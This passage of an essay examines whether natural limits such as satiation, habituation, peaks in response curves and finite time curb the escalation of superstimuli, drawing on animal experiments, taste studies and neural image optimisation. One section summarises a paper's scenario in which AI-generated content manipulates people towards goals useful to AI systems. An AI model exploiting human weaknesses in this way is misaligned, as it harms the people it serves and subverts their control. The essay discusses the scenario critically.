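# Natural limits on superstimuli: satiation, habituation and finite attention

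## What is supposed to escalate, and what might stop it?

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is a stimulus, usually artificial, that draws a stronger response from an animal or person than the natural thing the response evolved for. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen named the phenomenon in the mid-twentieth century, after years of testing how birds and fish reacted to models of eggs, beaks and rivals. Writers on food, pornography, television and social media have since borrowed the idea to explain why people consume things in quantities that do them no good. The accompanying worry is escalation, in which producers make such stimuli ever stronger, more varied or more plentiful. The usual reply is that escalation cannot go on for long, because people get full, get bored, run out of time and learn to be wary.

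Tinbergen (1948) argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that inborn behaviour never reacts to a whole situation, only to a few parts of it, which he called sign stimuli. A territorial robin will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. A male stickleback, a small fish, will court a crude dummy with a swollen belly but take little notice of a real dead female without one. This selectivity makes superstimuli possible. If a response depends on one feature, an experimenter can exaggerate that feature beyond anything found in nature, and the response may strengthen with it.

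Eggs gave the clearest results. Tinbergen found that herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily if the shape was right, though red ones provoked them to peck. His group at Leiden worked on the species from 1935 to 1949, according to *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, an overview of the research, and a group at Groningen that included his former pupil Gerard Baerends then studied it for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made square, glass and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that dots and colour mattered little, and that a gull would go to great lengths to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. In the group's own results, colour and speckling mattered somewhat more. Its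 most successful dummy, which was green, densely speckled and one and a half times the size of a real egg, clearly outdid real eggs.

Other birds respond to other exaggerations. Etcoff (2017), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, a short essay, describes plovers that preferred eggs with black spots on white to their own drab brown ones, and oystercatchers that rolled huge eggs into their nests. Barrett (2010), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, a book on the human parallels, describes songbirds that left their own pale eggs for bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots, so large that the birds kept sliding off and climbing back on. The equally famous claim that gull chicks peck hardest at anything long and red is shakier. *Tinbergen revisited*, a replication, points out that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a model beak with a black patch than at one with a red patch.

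Processed food is the most common human example. Tinbergen had noticed that the effects of separate features add up, so that an animal responds to the total, largely regardless of which part supplies it. He gave the everyday example of appetite, which the sight of food, lively company or an attractive table can each raise. A packaged snack combines sugar, fat, salt, crunch and a bright wrapper. In Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), Barrett argues that the urges behind eating formed over hundreds of thousands of years of scarcity and that a world of plenty now subverts them. The article also describes advertising that blasts people with "supernormal foods". This argument by analogy with the birds helps explain why such food is hard to resist, but it cannot show how much more people eat because of the exaggeration. Measuring that takes feeding trials.

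### Why producers escalate

People make their own supernormal stimuli and have to live among them, whereas a gull encounters a giant plaster egg only if a biologist puts one there. Barrett sees this as the main difference between the supermarket and the laboratory. Etcoff adds that other animals also exaggerate their signals, sometimes in an arms race between deception and detection, but that they mostly have to wait for genetic change, while humans can deliberately adjust a signal and see the effect at once.

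Competition gives firms a motive to escalate, because the product that draws the stronger response wins the sale or the view. Suppose two firms sell similar biscuits and one makes its biscuit slightly sweeter. If some buyers switch, the other firm has to match the change or lose shelf space, and the next round starts from the sweeter biscuit. This can happen without either firm wanting people to eat more than is good for them. The same thing happens when firms compete for attention. If a video platform ranks clips by watch time, a clip that holds viewers for forty seconds displaces one that holds them for thirty, and its imitators start from forty. What buyers would think of the result in ten years affects this process only if it changes what they buy today.

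A producer has a reason to stop when a stronger version no longer wins customers, or wins too few to cover its cost. That point may be far from the level that best serves the consumer. But escalation can also happen without overshoot, which is consumption or intensity beyond that level. In her studies, Etcoff found that make-up draws a more positive response to the same face by sharpening the contrast between a woman's features and the surrounding skin. This exaggeration succeeds without obviously making the people who look at the face worse off. Barrett also accepts that supernormal stimuli do not always cause problems.

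Software has made the search for stronger versions much faster. An A/B test shows two versions to two groups of users and keeps the one that scores better, and a platform can run such tests all day. An optimiser can work without an audience. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity and adjusted an image step by step to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. The final image produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a photograph of a face did. The paper did not test the image on people in a scanner, and optimisers are known for finding quirks of the model they work against. Still, the method is close to Baerends's work with paint and plaster, except that a model's predictions take the place of a gull's responses.

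Generative AI also lowers the cost of producing each version. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that the mass appeal of AI-made art follows directly from how the models are trained. The same paper warns against treating the enormous rate at which people post such content as a measure of its appeal. *How reality turns to slop*, a forum essay, calls AI slop (low-effort machine-made content) "hyperpalatable", a term borrowed from food.

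### The dispute about AI

The best-known warning comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by machines. The paper notes that, until now, humans have had to make, choose and pass on every song, belief and custom, and that harmful ones became harder to sustain when the communities that held them failed. It argues that AI is the first technology that could take over all of those roles. AI could also search through possible cultural products much faster than people can, leaving societies less time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness people have slowly learned towards spam.

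Kulveit and colleagues suggest that, in the most extreme version of this scenario, AI-generated content and conversations with AI systems might become superstimuli "far more potent" than today's social media, exploiting human weaknesses and directing human energy towards goals useful to AI systems. They don't say how "far more potent" would be measured, so it is hard to know what would count against the claim. The scenario also combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the content will attract people more strongly than social media feeds do now, and the second is that this attraction will serve somebody or something other than the person who feels it.

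Sceptics mainly dispute the claim about strength. Their case is a group of related arguments rather than one author's position. One common version, which Naked Capitalism's *AI-Induced Cultural Stagnation Is No Longer Speculation* (2026) attributes to champions of the technology, is that people fear cultural decline with every new invention and that humans will remain the final judges of creative work. This is reassuring, but it includes no mechanism that would limit escalation. The more serious version is that escalation limits itself, and it rests on five proposed limits.

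- There may be a ceiling on response. An animal has only so much response to give, and past some point on the response gradient (the curve of response against the strength of a feature) more of the feature may add nothing or put the animal off. Exaggeration can certainly fail: when researchers played cuckoo chicks' begging calls to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food, the males brought less (*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*).
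- Habituation is a declining response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to tired senses or muscles. Goethe-Institut's *Studio Ghibli style and the draining of meaning* compares the flood of AI images in the manner of the Japanese animation studio to saying a word over and over until it turns into noise.
- Satiety stops a meal. Stomachs fill, gut hormones signal that enough has arrived, and even without a bodily signal the enjoyment of a thing falls while a person is consuming it and recovers after a break.
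- Hours are finite. Nobody has more than 24 in a day or can attend to much at once, so a new entertainment must sooner or later take its time from an old one.
- Consumers learn. In the experiments of *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred AI-made adverts to human-made ones by about 18 percentage points overall, but the advantage vanished for adverts that pressed them to buy before stocks ran out. The paper's explanation is that shoppers have learned to resist that particular push.

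Barrett's own hopes rest on the last of these. Humans, Barrett writes, can notice that they are sitting on a polka-dotted plaster egg "and climb off". Mishra (2025), in *Supernormal stimuli from birds to bots*, is less hopeful, and cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said that decades of studying errors of judgement had taught him to recognise them but not to avoid them. Barrett and Mishra are discussing slightly different abilities, since someone can know that the egg is plaster and still not climb off.

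### Four things a limit could bound

Much of the argument between the two sides goes wrong because the word "limit" could refer to a limit on at least four things.

Tinbergen measured the response to a single exposure, such as how hard a fish attacks or how readily a gull sits on an egg. In a person, that response might be the pleasure of one biscuit or the pull of one video. The amount consumed is a total over time, measured in calories, glasses or hours. It can rise while the response to each exposure falls, because a person who gets less pleasure from each biscuit may eat more of them.

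The harm depends on the amount consumed, but also on what the consumption displaces and how long it goes on. Barrett's songbird can sit on only one nest at a time, which puts a firm upper limit on both its response and its hours on the plaster egg, but the eggs it has abandoned still go cold.

The influence gained is the change in what people believe, choose or do for somebody else's benefit, and it need not take any extra time. An advert fills the same space whether or not it persuades, and two news channels with equal audiences can push their viewers in opposite directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they interacted with AI systems, compared with 9 points after they interacted with other people. Capping the hours people spend in such conversations would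 not by itself cap the effect on their beliefs. Experiments like this mostly measure what people report straight afterwards, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts in ordinary life.

Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about influence and harm, while most of the sceptic's limits act on the response or the amount. Both sides can therefore be right, and further argument is needed to show that a limit on one of these four also limits another.

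Suppose someone drank two glasses of wine a night at thirty and a bottle a night at forty, and has drunk a bottle and a half, or nine glasses, every night for the ten years since. Consumption has stopped rising, as the sceptic predicted, and several of the limits apply: each glass has less effect than it used to, a tenth brings on nausea, and the evening is only so long. But liver damage keeps building up at this steady intake, and drinking may increasingly determine which friends the drinker sees and which jobs the drinker can hold.

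If b is the amount at which a person is best off and c is the amount at which consumption stops rising, the overshoot is c − b. If this drinker levels off at nine glasses a night and can drink no more than one without harm, c is nine, b is at most one, and the overshoot is at least eight glasses. The existence of a limit means only that c is finite. To reassure anyone, the sceptic has to show that c is close to b, which takes evidence about the particular product and its users.

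The value of c can also change. If nausea stops the drinker at nine glasses, a wine that caused less nausea would raise the stopping point, and a firm would sell more of it.

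## Is there a strongest possible stimulus?

A ceiling on response would stop escalation even if people never got bored, full or short of time. Whether one exists depends on the shape of the response gradient. If the gradient has a peak, the stimulus at that peak is the strongest possible, and a producer who goes beyond it loses customers. If the gradient only rises, a producer always has a reason to go further.

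Experimenters have found both peaked and rising response curves. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviews work from biology and psychology on how animals respond to stimuli that differ from the ones they know. The patterns were much the same in insects, fish, birds and mammals, including humans, and for both learned and inborn responses. The shape of the curve depended on how the experimenter changed the stimulus. Changing the colour of a light or the pitch of a tone rearranges a roughly constant amount of stimulation on the sense organs, and the curve is bell-shaped, with a peak close to the familiar stimulus and not much higher than the response to it. Making a light brighter or a noise louder increases the amount of stimulation, and the curve often keeps rising, with some unfamiliar stimuli drawing a considerably stronger response than the familiar one.

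Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, trace the difference to the receptor cells. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each cell, from 0 to 1, and measure the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying their activations cell by cell and adding the products. Suppose an eye has two cells, and a familiar light activates them at 0.6 and 0.2. The light's overlap with itself is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. A change of colour that swaps the two activations lowers the overlap to 0.24. A brighter light that raises them to 0.9 and 0.3 increases it to 0.60, so it overlaps with the animal's experience more than the familiar light does. In their model, an animal responds according to a stimulus's overlap with what it has learned to approach, minus its overlap with what it has learned to ignore. As intensity increases, the result of that subtraction grows linearly until the cells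 reach their maximum activation.

Responses can rise towards weaker stimuli as well as stronger ones. In one experiment, rats learned to respond to one of two noises, at 78 and 87 decibels, and to ignore the other. Their responses rose in the direction away from the ignored noise, whether it was the louder or the quieter of the two. Male grayling butterflies chased dummy females more often the darker the dummy was. Size seems to work like intensity. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats trained with a 50-centimetre panel responded more strongly to a 100-centimetre one.

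Responses that rise across the whole range tested may still fall at more extreme stimuli. The range mattered for pigeons that had learned to peck at one brightness of light and not at another. Of six birds tested with only three brightnesses beyond the trained one, two responded most to the most extreme brightness. In all six birds tested over a wider range, responses peaked and then fell.

### How peak shift works

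Bell-shaped response curves leave some room for exaggeration because of peak shift, in which an animal responds most strongly to a stimulus slightly more extreme than the familiar one, on the side away from what it learned to avoid. The psychologists Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull proposed the classic explanation in the 1930s and 1940s. In their account, experience with a rewarded stimulus creates a bell-shaped curve of attraction centred on it, and experience with an unrewarded stimulus creates a similar curve of inhibition. The animal's response is the attraction minus the inhibition.

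Suppose the rewarded stimulus lies at 0, the unrewarded one lies at −1, and the inhibition is half as strong as the attraction. Distances are in units of the bells' standard deviation, which measures their width. Then

R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2)

| Position x | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response R | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

At x = 0 the bell-shaped attraction curve is flat, so a small increase in x barely reduces attraction, while inhibition falls steeply. The response therefore rises at first. Further out, attraction falls faster than inhibition, and the response declines. It peaks where x = 0.5·(x+1)·exp(−x−0.5), at about x = 0.29, where it is about 6% stronger than at x = 0. By x = 0.6 that gain is gone, and by x = 2 most of the response is too.

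The 6% depends on the strength of the inhibition, which is an arbitrary choice. If inhibition is as strong as attraction, the response to the familiar stimulus drops to 0.39 and the peak is 0.56, a gain of 42%. But the peak is still only about half a unit from the familiar stimulus, and the gain has gone by x = 1.2, so a producer in this situation benefits only from a small exaggeration.

Pigeons rewarded for pecking at yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres, but not at a nearby wavelength, responded most to light on the side of 550 away from the unrewarded wavelength. This peak shift was larger when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to 550. Pigeons trained on a 1,000-hertz tone against silence had no unrewarded tone to avoid, and they responded most to the 1,000-hertz tone itself. Two unrewarded stimuli, one on each side of the rewarded one, should cancel each other's effects, according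 to *When time matters*, a 2026 paper on conditioning, and an earlier experiment with people found no shift in that arrangement. Peak shift also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Young zebra finches learn what each sex looks like from their parents, and males grow up to prefer a beak colour that differs from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

Subtracting one bell-shaped curve from another is still only an approximation. It explained only part of how ants responded to odours in *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, and, as Ghirlanda and Enquist point out, no combination of bell-shaped curves produces the ever-rising curves found for intensity. People add a complication because they can work out rules, and someone who has concluded that bigger is better can apply that rule to any size. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift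 in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift appears where something hinders rule use.

A real product also has many features. If their effects add up, as Tinbergen thought, making each of ten features 6% more effective makes the whole product only 6% more effective. If the effects multiplied instead, the product would become roughly 80% more effective, so a low ceiling on each feature would limit the whole product much less.

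### A shell that is never too big, and a call that fails

The best recent case of an open-ended preference comes from a small Lake Tanganyika fish that lives in empty snail shells. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (2020), Bose, Windorfer and colleagues scanned a shell, printed plastic copies ranging from three standard deviations below the average wild shell to three above it, and gave each fish seven to choose from. They ran four tests with twenty fish in each, and each fish had 20 hours to settle, usually in each of four trials. When overall size varied, the average preferred shell was 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, close to the largest on offer. The average was 2.1 when only length varied and 1.4 for the width of the opening, but choices of opening width were so spread out that the preference was weak. Fish also strongly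 preferred shells without holes.

The fish's preference for longer shells had not declined by the end of the test, but the test only went up to three standard deviations above the mean. That is a length of about 61 millimetres, and the longest of the 113 wild shells that the researchers measured was 60. Bose and colleagues say that a formal test for supernormal stimuli would need larger copies. A longer shell lets the fish retreat further from a predator, so at these sizes the preference may benefit them.

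Barn swallows seem to be the opposite case, because they brought less food when they heard cuckoo chicks. An experiment at 93 nests in north-eastern China over three breeding seasons played an hour of each recording and compared it with an hour of silence. Both parents fed their chicks less often during the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers, the cuckoo's usual local host. Only fathers also did so during the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows. Cuckoo calls do work on other birds. A single cuckoo chick can get as much food from Eurasian reed warblers as a whole brood of their own, and in another experiment red-winged blackbirds brought more food when they heard cuckoo calls.

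*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* explains the swallows' response as a mismatch, in which a call that evolved to exploit one host fails on another. That limits how widely one exaggerated signal works, which would constrain a producer who could make only one version, but it isn't evidence of a ceiling on intensity. The cuckoo calls were quieter than the swallow calls, at about 62 and 59 decibels against 66, so the parents weren't reacting to excess volume. The swallow-raised cuckoo was also a single older chick, recorded on a phone.

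### The bliss point

Liking for a taste can rise with its intensity and then fall. *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models* credits Joseph Priestley, in 1775, and Wilhelm Wundt, in 1874, with first reporting this inverted U. The food industry calls the top of the curve the bliss point. In Retro Report's short film *Bliss Point*, the market researcher Howard Moskowitz describes giving people about eight sugar solutions and asking how sweet each was and how much they liked it. As the sugar increased, liking rose, peaked and fell.

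As sugar is added, a drink can keep tasting sweeter long after most people have stopped enjoying the increase. In *The Sweetness and Pleasantness of Sugars*, Moskowitz (1971) tested 43 sugars and found that for most of them perceived sweetness (S) grew as a power of concentration (C), S = kCⁿ, which has no peak.

The peak also varies widely from person to person. Davidovich, Shestakova and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards*, had 100 people taste and spit out five strengths of sugar water and rate each from −100 to +100. They classed the 28 people who gave the strongest solution their highest rating as sweet-likers. The last column below weights the two groups by their size.

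| Sugar (grams per litre) | 28 sweet-likers | 72 others | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | −7.6 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| 34 | −5.9 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| 72 | 12.0 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| 144 | 31.1 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| 284 | 51.1 | −16.4 | 2.5 |

Iatridi, Armitage and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle*, tested 274 young adults in Britain and the United States with solutions of up to 342 grams of sugar per litre, well over twice the concentration in a typical cola. Liking rose with sugar in one group, fell in another, and peaked in the middle of the range in a third. Average liking across the whole sample followed an inverted U, but more than a quarter of the participants had no peak anywhere in the range.

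Even people whose liking peaks at a certain sweetness may have a second response that does not peak. *Learned Liking Versus Inborn Delight* compared juice at each adult's preferred sweetness with juice that the same adult found too sweet to drink. Both set off the tongue movements that newborn babies make in response to sweetness, but people enjoyed the movements only with the undrinkable juice. This suggests that the inborn pleasure increases with sweetness, and that the peak comes from learning how sweet a familiar drink should be. If so, the sweetness people like most could change as they get used to sweeter drinks.

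Complexity is the other feature with a famous inverted U. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people prefer pictures and music of intermediate complexity, because simple ones arouse them too little and very complex ones too much. Several studies of music have found this curve, but *Examining Complexity across Domains* also lists many that found a straight line or no clear relationship, and Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016), in *Berlyne Revisited*, judged that the theory still lacked converging evidence. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, offer a reason. They asked 30 people to rate computer-generated grey images and grouped the people by their ratings. One group liked images less as complexity rose, and another liked them more. The inverted U appeared only when the researchers averaged the groups together.

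The inverted U is good evidence that a single product for everyone has a best level of sweetness or complexity, but much weaker evidence that each person has a best level of their own.

### Images made for neurons

Experiments on vision now search for the strongest stimulus directly. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network trained on images to design new pictures that strongly activated chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of the macaque monkey's visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied a later stage, the inferior temporal cortex, and altered ordinary photographs instead. On the first day they recorded how a handful of neural sites in a monkey responded to natural images. Overnight they fitted a network to those responses and used it to adjust the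 pixels of new photographs. On the second day they showed the monkey the original and altered versions.

At one site, the 50 original photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes a second, and the altered ones averaged 514. At a second site, the originals produced between 78 and 223, and the altered ones averaged 252. At a third, the altered photographs averaged 152, within the originals' range of 27 to 164. The alterations were nearly invisible.

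Natural images, then, don't produce the strongest possible response in at least some neurons. At the first site, a slight rearrangement of pixels raised the response far above anything a natural photograph had produced, which is surprising given the bell-shaped curves. The likely reason is that Ghirlanda and Enquist were describing experiments that vary one feature at a time, whereas the network could change thousands of pixels together. Even if the response has a low peak along each single feature, it could still have a much higher one for some combination that nobody would think to try.

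There is less evidence from humans. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) started from random noise and adjusted it over 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response of a chosen brain region. They then showed the resulting images to people in a scanner. Images made for the face area activated that area more than images made for other regions did, even in people whose brain data had not been used to design them. This comparison was between artificial images, so it does not show that they activate the face area more than a good photograph of a face would. *NeuroVolve* (2025) aims to produce images tailored to an individual's brain and to a response the user specifies.

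There are two reasons to be cautious about using these results to make forecasts about entertainment. Gaziv and colleagues found that their network generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed, which is a reason to discount untested predictions, including the fourfold response to an optimised face in the TRIBE v2 work. The experiments also measured brain activity rather than preference, and a stronger neural response doesn't show that an animal wants to keep looking.

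### What has a peak and what may not

Most people like sweetness best at an intermediate level, and the same is true of complexity, at least for a mixed audience. Size and loudness may have no such peak within the range that producers can use. The shells and the rats' panels suggest that a bigger stimulus often gets a stronger response. Lights, sounds and objects must eventually become too bright, loud or large for people to like, but that point can be far above the familiar level.

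Response gradients apply to features of a single exposure, so they don't apply to frequency or the number of options. A biscuit at its bliss point can still be sold in twice as many places. More options can also raise the average response without changing anybody's curve. In the sugar experiment, the best single drink for all 100 people contained 72 grams per litre and earned an average rating of 14. If the sweet-likers had a drink with 284 grams per litre and everyone else kept the 72-gram drink, the average would be 25. Moskowitz drew the same conclusion about Prego spaghetti sauce, where he found groups of bliss points instead of one. The brand went from three or four varieties to 37.

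## Does habituation slow escalation or drive it?

*Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, an encyclopedia entry, introduces habituation with the example of a cat that turns its head when a bell rings but stops after many rings. The first relay in its hearing pathway still responds as strongly as before, so its ears haven't tired. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn its head at the next ring. This return of the response after something new is called dishabituation.

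Sceptics of escalation argue that if a product gives less pleasure every time, people should lose interest in it, however exaggerated it was at the start. But a firm that can see its audience getting bored can introduce something new to revive their interest.

### What wears off and what brings it back

Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer set out nine features of habituation in 1966. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* lists them for students. Specialists met in August 2007 to update the list and published the result as *Habituation revisited* (2009). They made minor amendments and added a tenth feature, according to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019). The right-hand column below gives the obvious way for a producer to keep a response going.

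| Feature of habituation | What a producer can do |
|---|---|
| Repetition weakens the response until it levels off, sometimes after an initial rise | Expect any single item to wear out |
| The response recovers, at least partly, with rest | Bring old items back |
| After each recovery, repetition wears the response down faster | Rely on a comeback less each time |
| Frequent exposure wears the response down faster, but it also recovers faster | Space exposures |
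| Weak stimuli wear out faster, and very intense ones may not wear out at all | Raise the intensity |
| Exposure after the response has levelled off can delay recovery | Withdraw an item early |
| The decline is partly specific to the stimulus | Vary the content |
| A different stimulus, usually a strong one, revives the response to the old one | Interrupt with something new |
| Repeating the interruption weakens its effect | Change the interruption too |
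| Some of the decline can last for days or weeks | Keep enough items to rest each one |

Producers have a direct reason to escalate, because people habituate more slowly to stronger stimuli. It is less clear whether enjoyment also fades more slowly when the stimulus is stronger. In *Desire over Time*, a review of how enjoyment falls with repetition, Redden (2015) lists greater strength among the things that speed up the fall, but notes that the classic work on habituation found the opposite.

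Spacing may keep each exposure fresh but leave more lasting habituation. Animals that receive a stimulus at long intervals show less decline in response during the series. But when Davis gave every group the same test afterwards, the animals used to long intervals responded more weakly than those used to short ones (Gershman, 2024, *Habituation as optimal filtering*).

Most of this evidence concerns reflexes, such as flinching or turning towards a sound. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that the same ten features describe rewards. Laboratory animals will work to switch on a light, but their interest drops sharply within a session. The light meets no bodily need, so a full stomach can't explain the drop. Animals worked less for the light when it came more often, whereas they usually work more for food or water when those come more often.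 Lloyd and colleagues place rewards on a scale of how quickly animals habituate to them, with food and water at the slow end and mild sensory rewards at the fast end. Most songs, jokes and video clips presumably belong nearer to the light than to the food, which favours the sceptic.

The same evidence suggests that variety can counter habituation. Clinicians who use rewards to encourage a behaviour offer a menu of them because a single reward loses its effect. In an experiment with 46 undergraduates, summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, researchers changed the type, amount or schedule of reward in a computer task, or the cues that came before it. These changes reliably revived the students' declining responses.

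### A model of why repetition dulls a response

Organisms lose energy if they respond to every stimulus. *Mimosa*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets when touched, which reduces photosynthesis, but during rain it reopens them despite the drops. Gershman treats habituation as a solution to this problem. An organism receives noisy signals and has to infer whether their cause matters. It can do this by optimal filtering, which means making the best possible estimate of a hidden, changing quantity from such signals.

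In the model, the organism starts by expecting a signal strength of zero, without being sure of it, and updates this estimate with every signal according to Bayes' rule. Its response y is the probability that the true strength lies above a threshold ψ, which marks danger or importance:

y = Φ((x̂ − ψ)/σ)

Here x̂ is the current estimate, σ is the uncertainty about it, and Φ converts a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. In a simplified version, the true strength never changes, the threshold is 1, and the initial uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1. After n signals of strength s, the estimate is ns/(n + 1) and the uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1).

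| Signals received | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a weak signal (0.5) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Response to a strong signal (1.5) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

With the weak signal, the estimate settles below the threshold, and as the organism grows more certain, it rules out the remaining chance that the signal matters. With the strong signal, the same learning convinces the organism that the signal matters, and the response grows. Psychologists call this growth sensitisation, and experiments have found it with intense stimuli. In the full model, the signal's true strength can drift, so uncertainty returns during a rest and the response recovers. Learning about one stimulus also carries over to others, but less so the more they differ. A novel stimulus therefore draws a fresh response, although Gershman acknowledges that this result is more or less built into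 the assumptions.

If people's attention worked like this, a producer who pushed a stimulus above the threshold would turn a falling response into a rising one. But the model describes responses to possible threats. Someone may be unable to ignore a siren and still not want to hear it again, so the model supports the idea that intensity sustains attention more strongly than the idea that it sustains enjoyment.

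Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues defend a rival model, in which an animal comes to expect a stimulus where it has often met it, and responds less there. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to its setting. A producer might then revive the response to an old item just by presenting it somewhere else.

### How enjoyment fades in people

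People quickly tire of things they love. In one experiment, people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and by the sixth play they enjoyed it much less. Redden describes another in which people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, and their enjoyment had barely recovered three weeks later. It recovered fully only if the researchers first asked them to recall other artists they had heard in the meantime. Redden concludes that the decline comes partly from the body and the senses, and partly from the thought of having had the same thing repeatedly.

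How fast people consume something also affects how quickly they tire of it. In *Is variety the spice of life?* (2011), Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein asked 106 people to choose their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard nine plays drawn from all three. When the songs played back to back, people preferred the mixture. With a one-minute gap between songs, they preferred the favourite, and their enjoyment of it no longer fell detectably from one play to the next.

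In the second experiment, 70 students chose ten pieces of classical music from a library of nine. When there were two-minute gaps between pieces, students who chose all ten in advance picked more variety than those who chose one at a time, and enjoyed the music less. Without gaps, neither difference appeared. In the third experiment, 138 students chose beach photographs. Those who chose one at a time wanted less variety as the gaps grew from nothing to 90 seconds, though this pattern was statistically weak.

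These results suggest that an uninterrupted feed creates much of the need for variety by leaving out breaks. Listeners could avoid that need by pausing, but Redden reports that people are bad at this. People tired of a massage more slowly when it had breaks, yet those asked beforehand chose to have none. Producers also have little reason to insert breaks, since people in the first music experiment enjoyed the session as a whole more when it ran without gaps, so it is easier for both listeners and producers to keep the music going and change the song.

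Repetition is also less dull than people expect. O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, reports seven studies with 3,356 participants, on experiences including a museum exhibit, a film and a video game. In the museum study, researchers stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit and either asked them to predict how much they would enjoy going round again or sent them round again straight away. Those who went round again enjoyed it more than the others had predicted, probably because they noticed things they had missed. This weakens the sceptic's case a little, since people may drop an old pleasure before it has faded. Some of the demand for novelty therefore rests on a mistake, which producers of new things have no reason to correct. However, the visitors repeated the exhibit only once, and O'Brien told The Citizen, in *You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study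 finds*, that "in many cases, the novel option is better".

Average declines in enjoyment obscure differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) found three patterns: enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily, or drops quickly. Each person's pattern was fairly stable across stimuli and over time, and it affected whether and when they came back for more. If these findings hold, habituation protects some people much less than others, and those it protects least are likely to make up a large share of a product's heaviest users.

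### When fading pleasure raises the dose

The sceptic assumes that people stop when pleasure fades. Suppose the first video of the evening gives 10 units of pleasure, each later one gives 80% as much as the one before, and a book would give 4 units. Someone who switches to the book once it would give more pleasure than the next video watches five videos. If each video gave only 60% as much as the one before, they would stop after two, so faster fading would mean less watching.

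Now suppose the person keeps watching until they have had 20 units in total that evening. At 80% they need three videos, and at 60% they need four. At 50% they would never reach 20. Faster fading now means more watching, and only the stopping rule has changed.

The second rule resembles the hedonic treadmill, an idea that Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described in 1971, in which people have to keep finding new and better experiences just to stay as happy as they were. O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, gives the example of a new phone, which is thrilling to unbox and soon feels outdated. On this account, hedonic adaptation (the fading of pleasure or displeasure as a person gets used to its cause) leads people to buy the next phone. People can also adapt to unpleasant things. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, review evidence on noise, imprisonment and disability as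 well as on food, wealth and erotic images. The discomfort that might make somebody cut back could therefore fade along with the pleasure.

People may also keep wanting a reward after they stop enjoying it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* (Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues, 2026) summarises their account of addiction, in which repeated use makes some brain circuits oversensitive, so that people want the drug more when they see anything associated with it, even as they like it less. If Berridge and Robinson are right, people who enjoy a reward less won't necessarily consume less of it.

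The best-known evidence that intake can escalate in this way comes from rats. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment, published by Serge Ahmed and George Koob in 1998, in which rats could give themselves intravenous cocaine. Over 22 sessions, twelve rats had access for one hour a day and twelve for six hours. The one-hour rats took a low and steady amount. The six-hour rats took significantly more from the fifth session onwards, and their intake kept rising. They also came to take more in the first hour of each session, when both groups had access, so the longer sessions alone didn't explain the difference.

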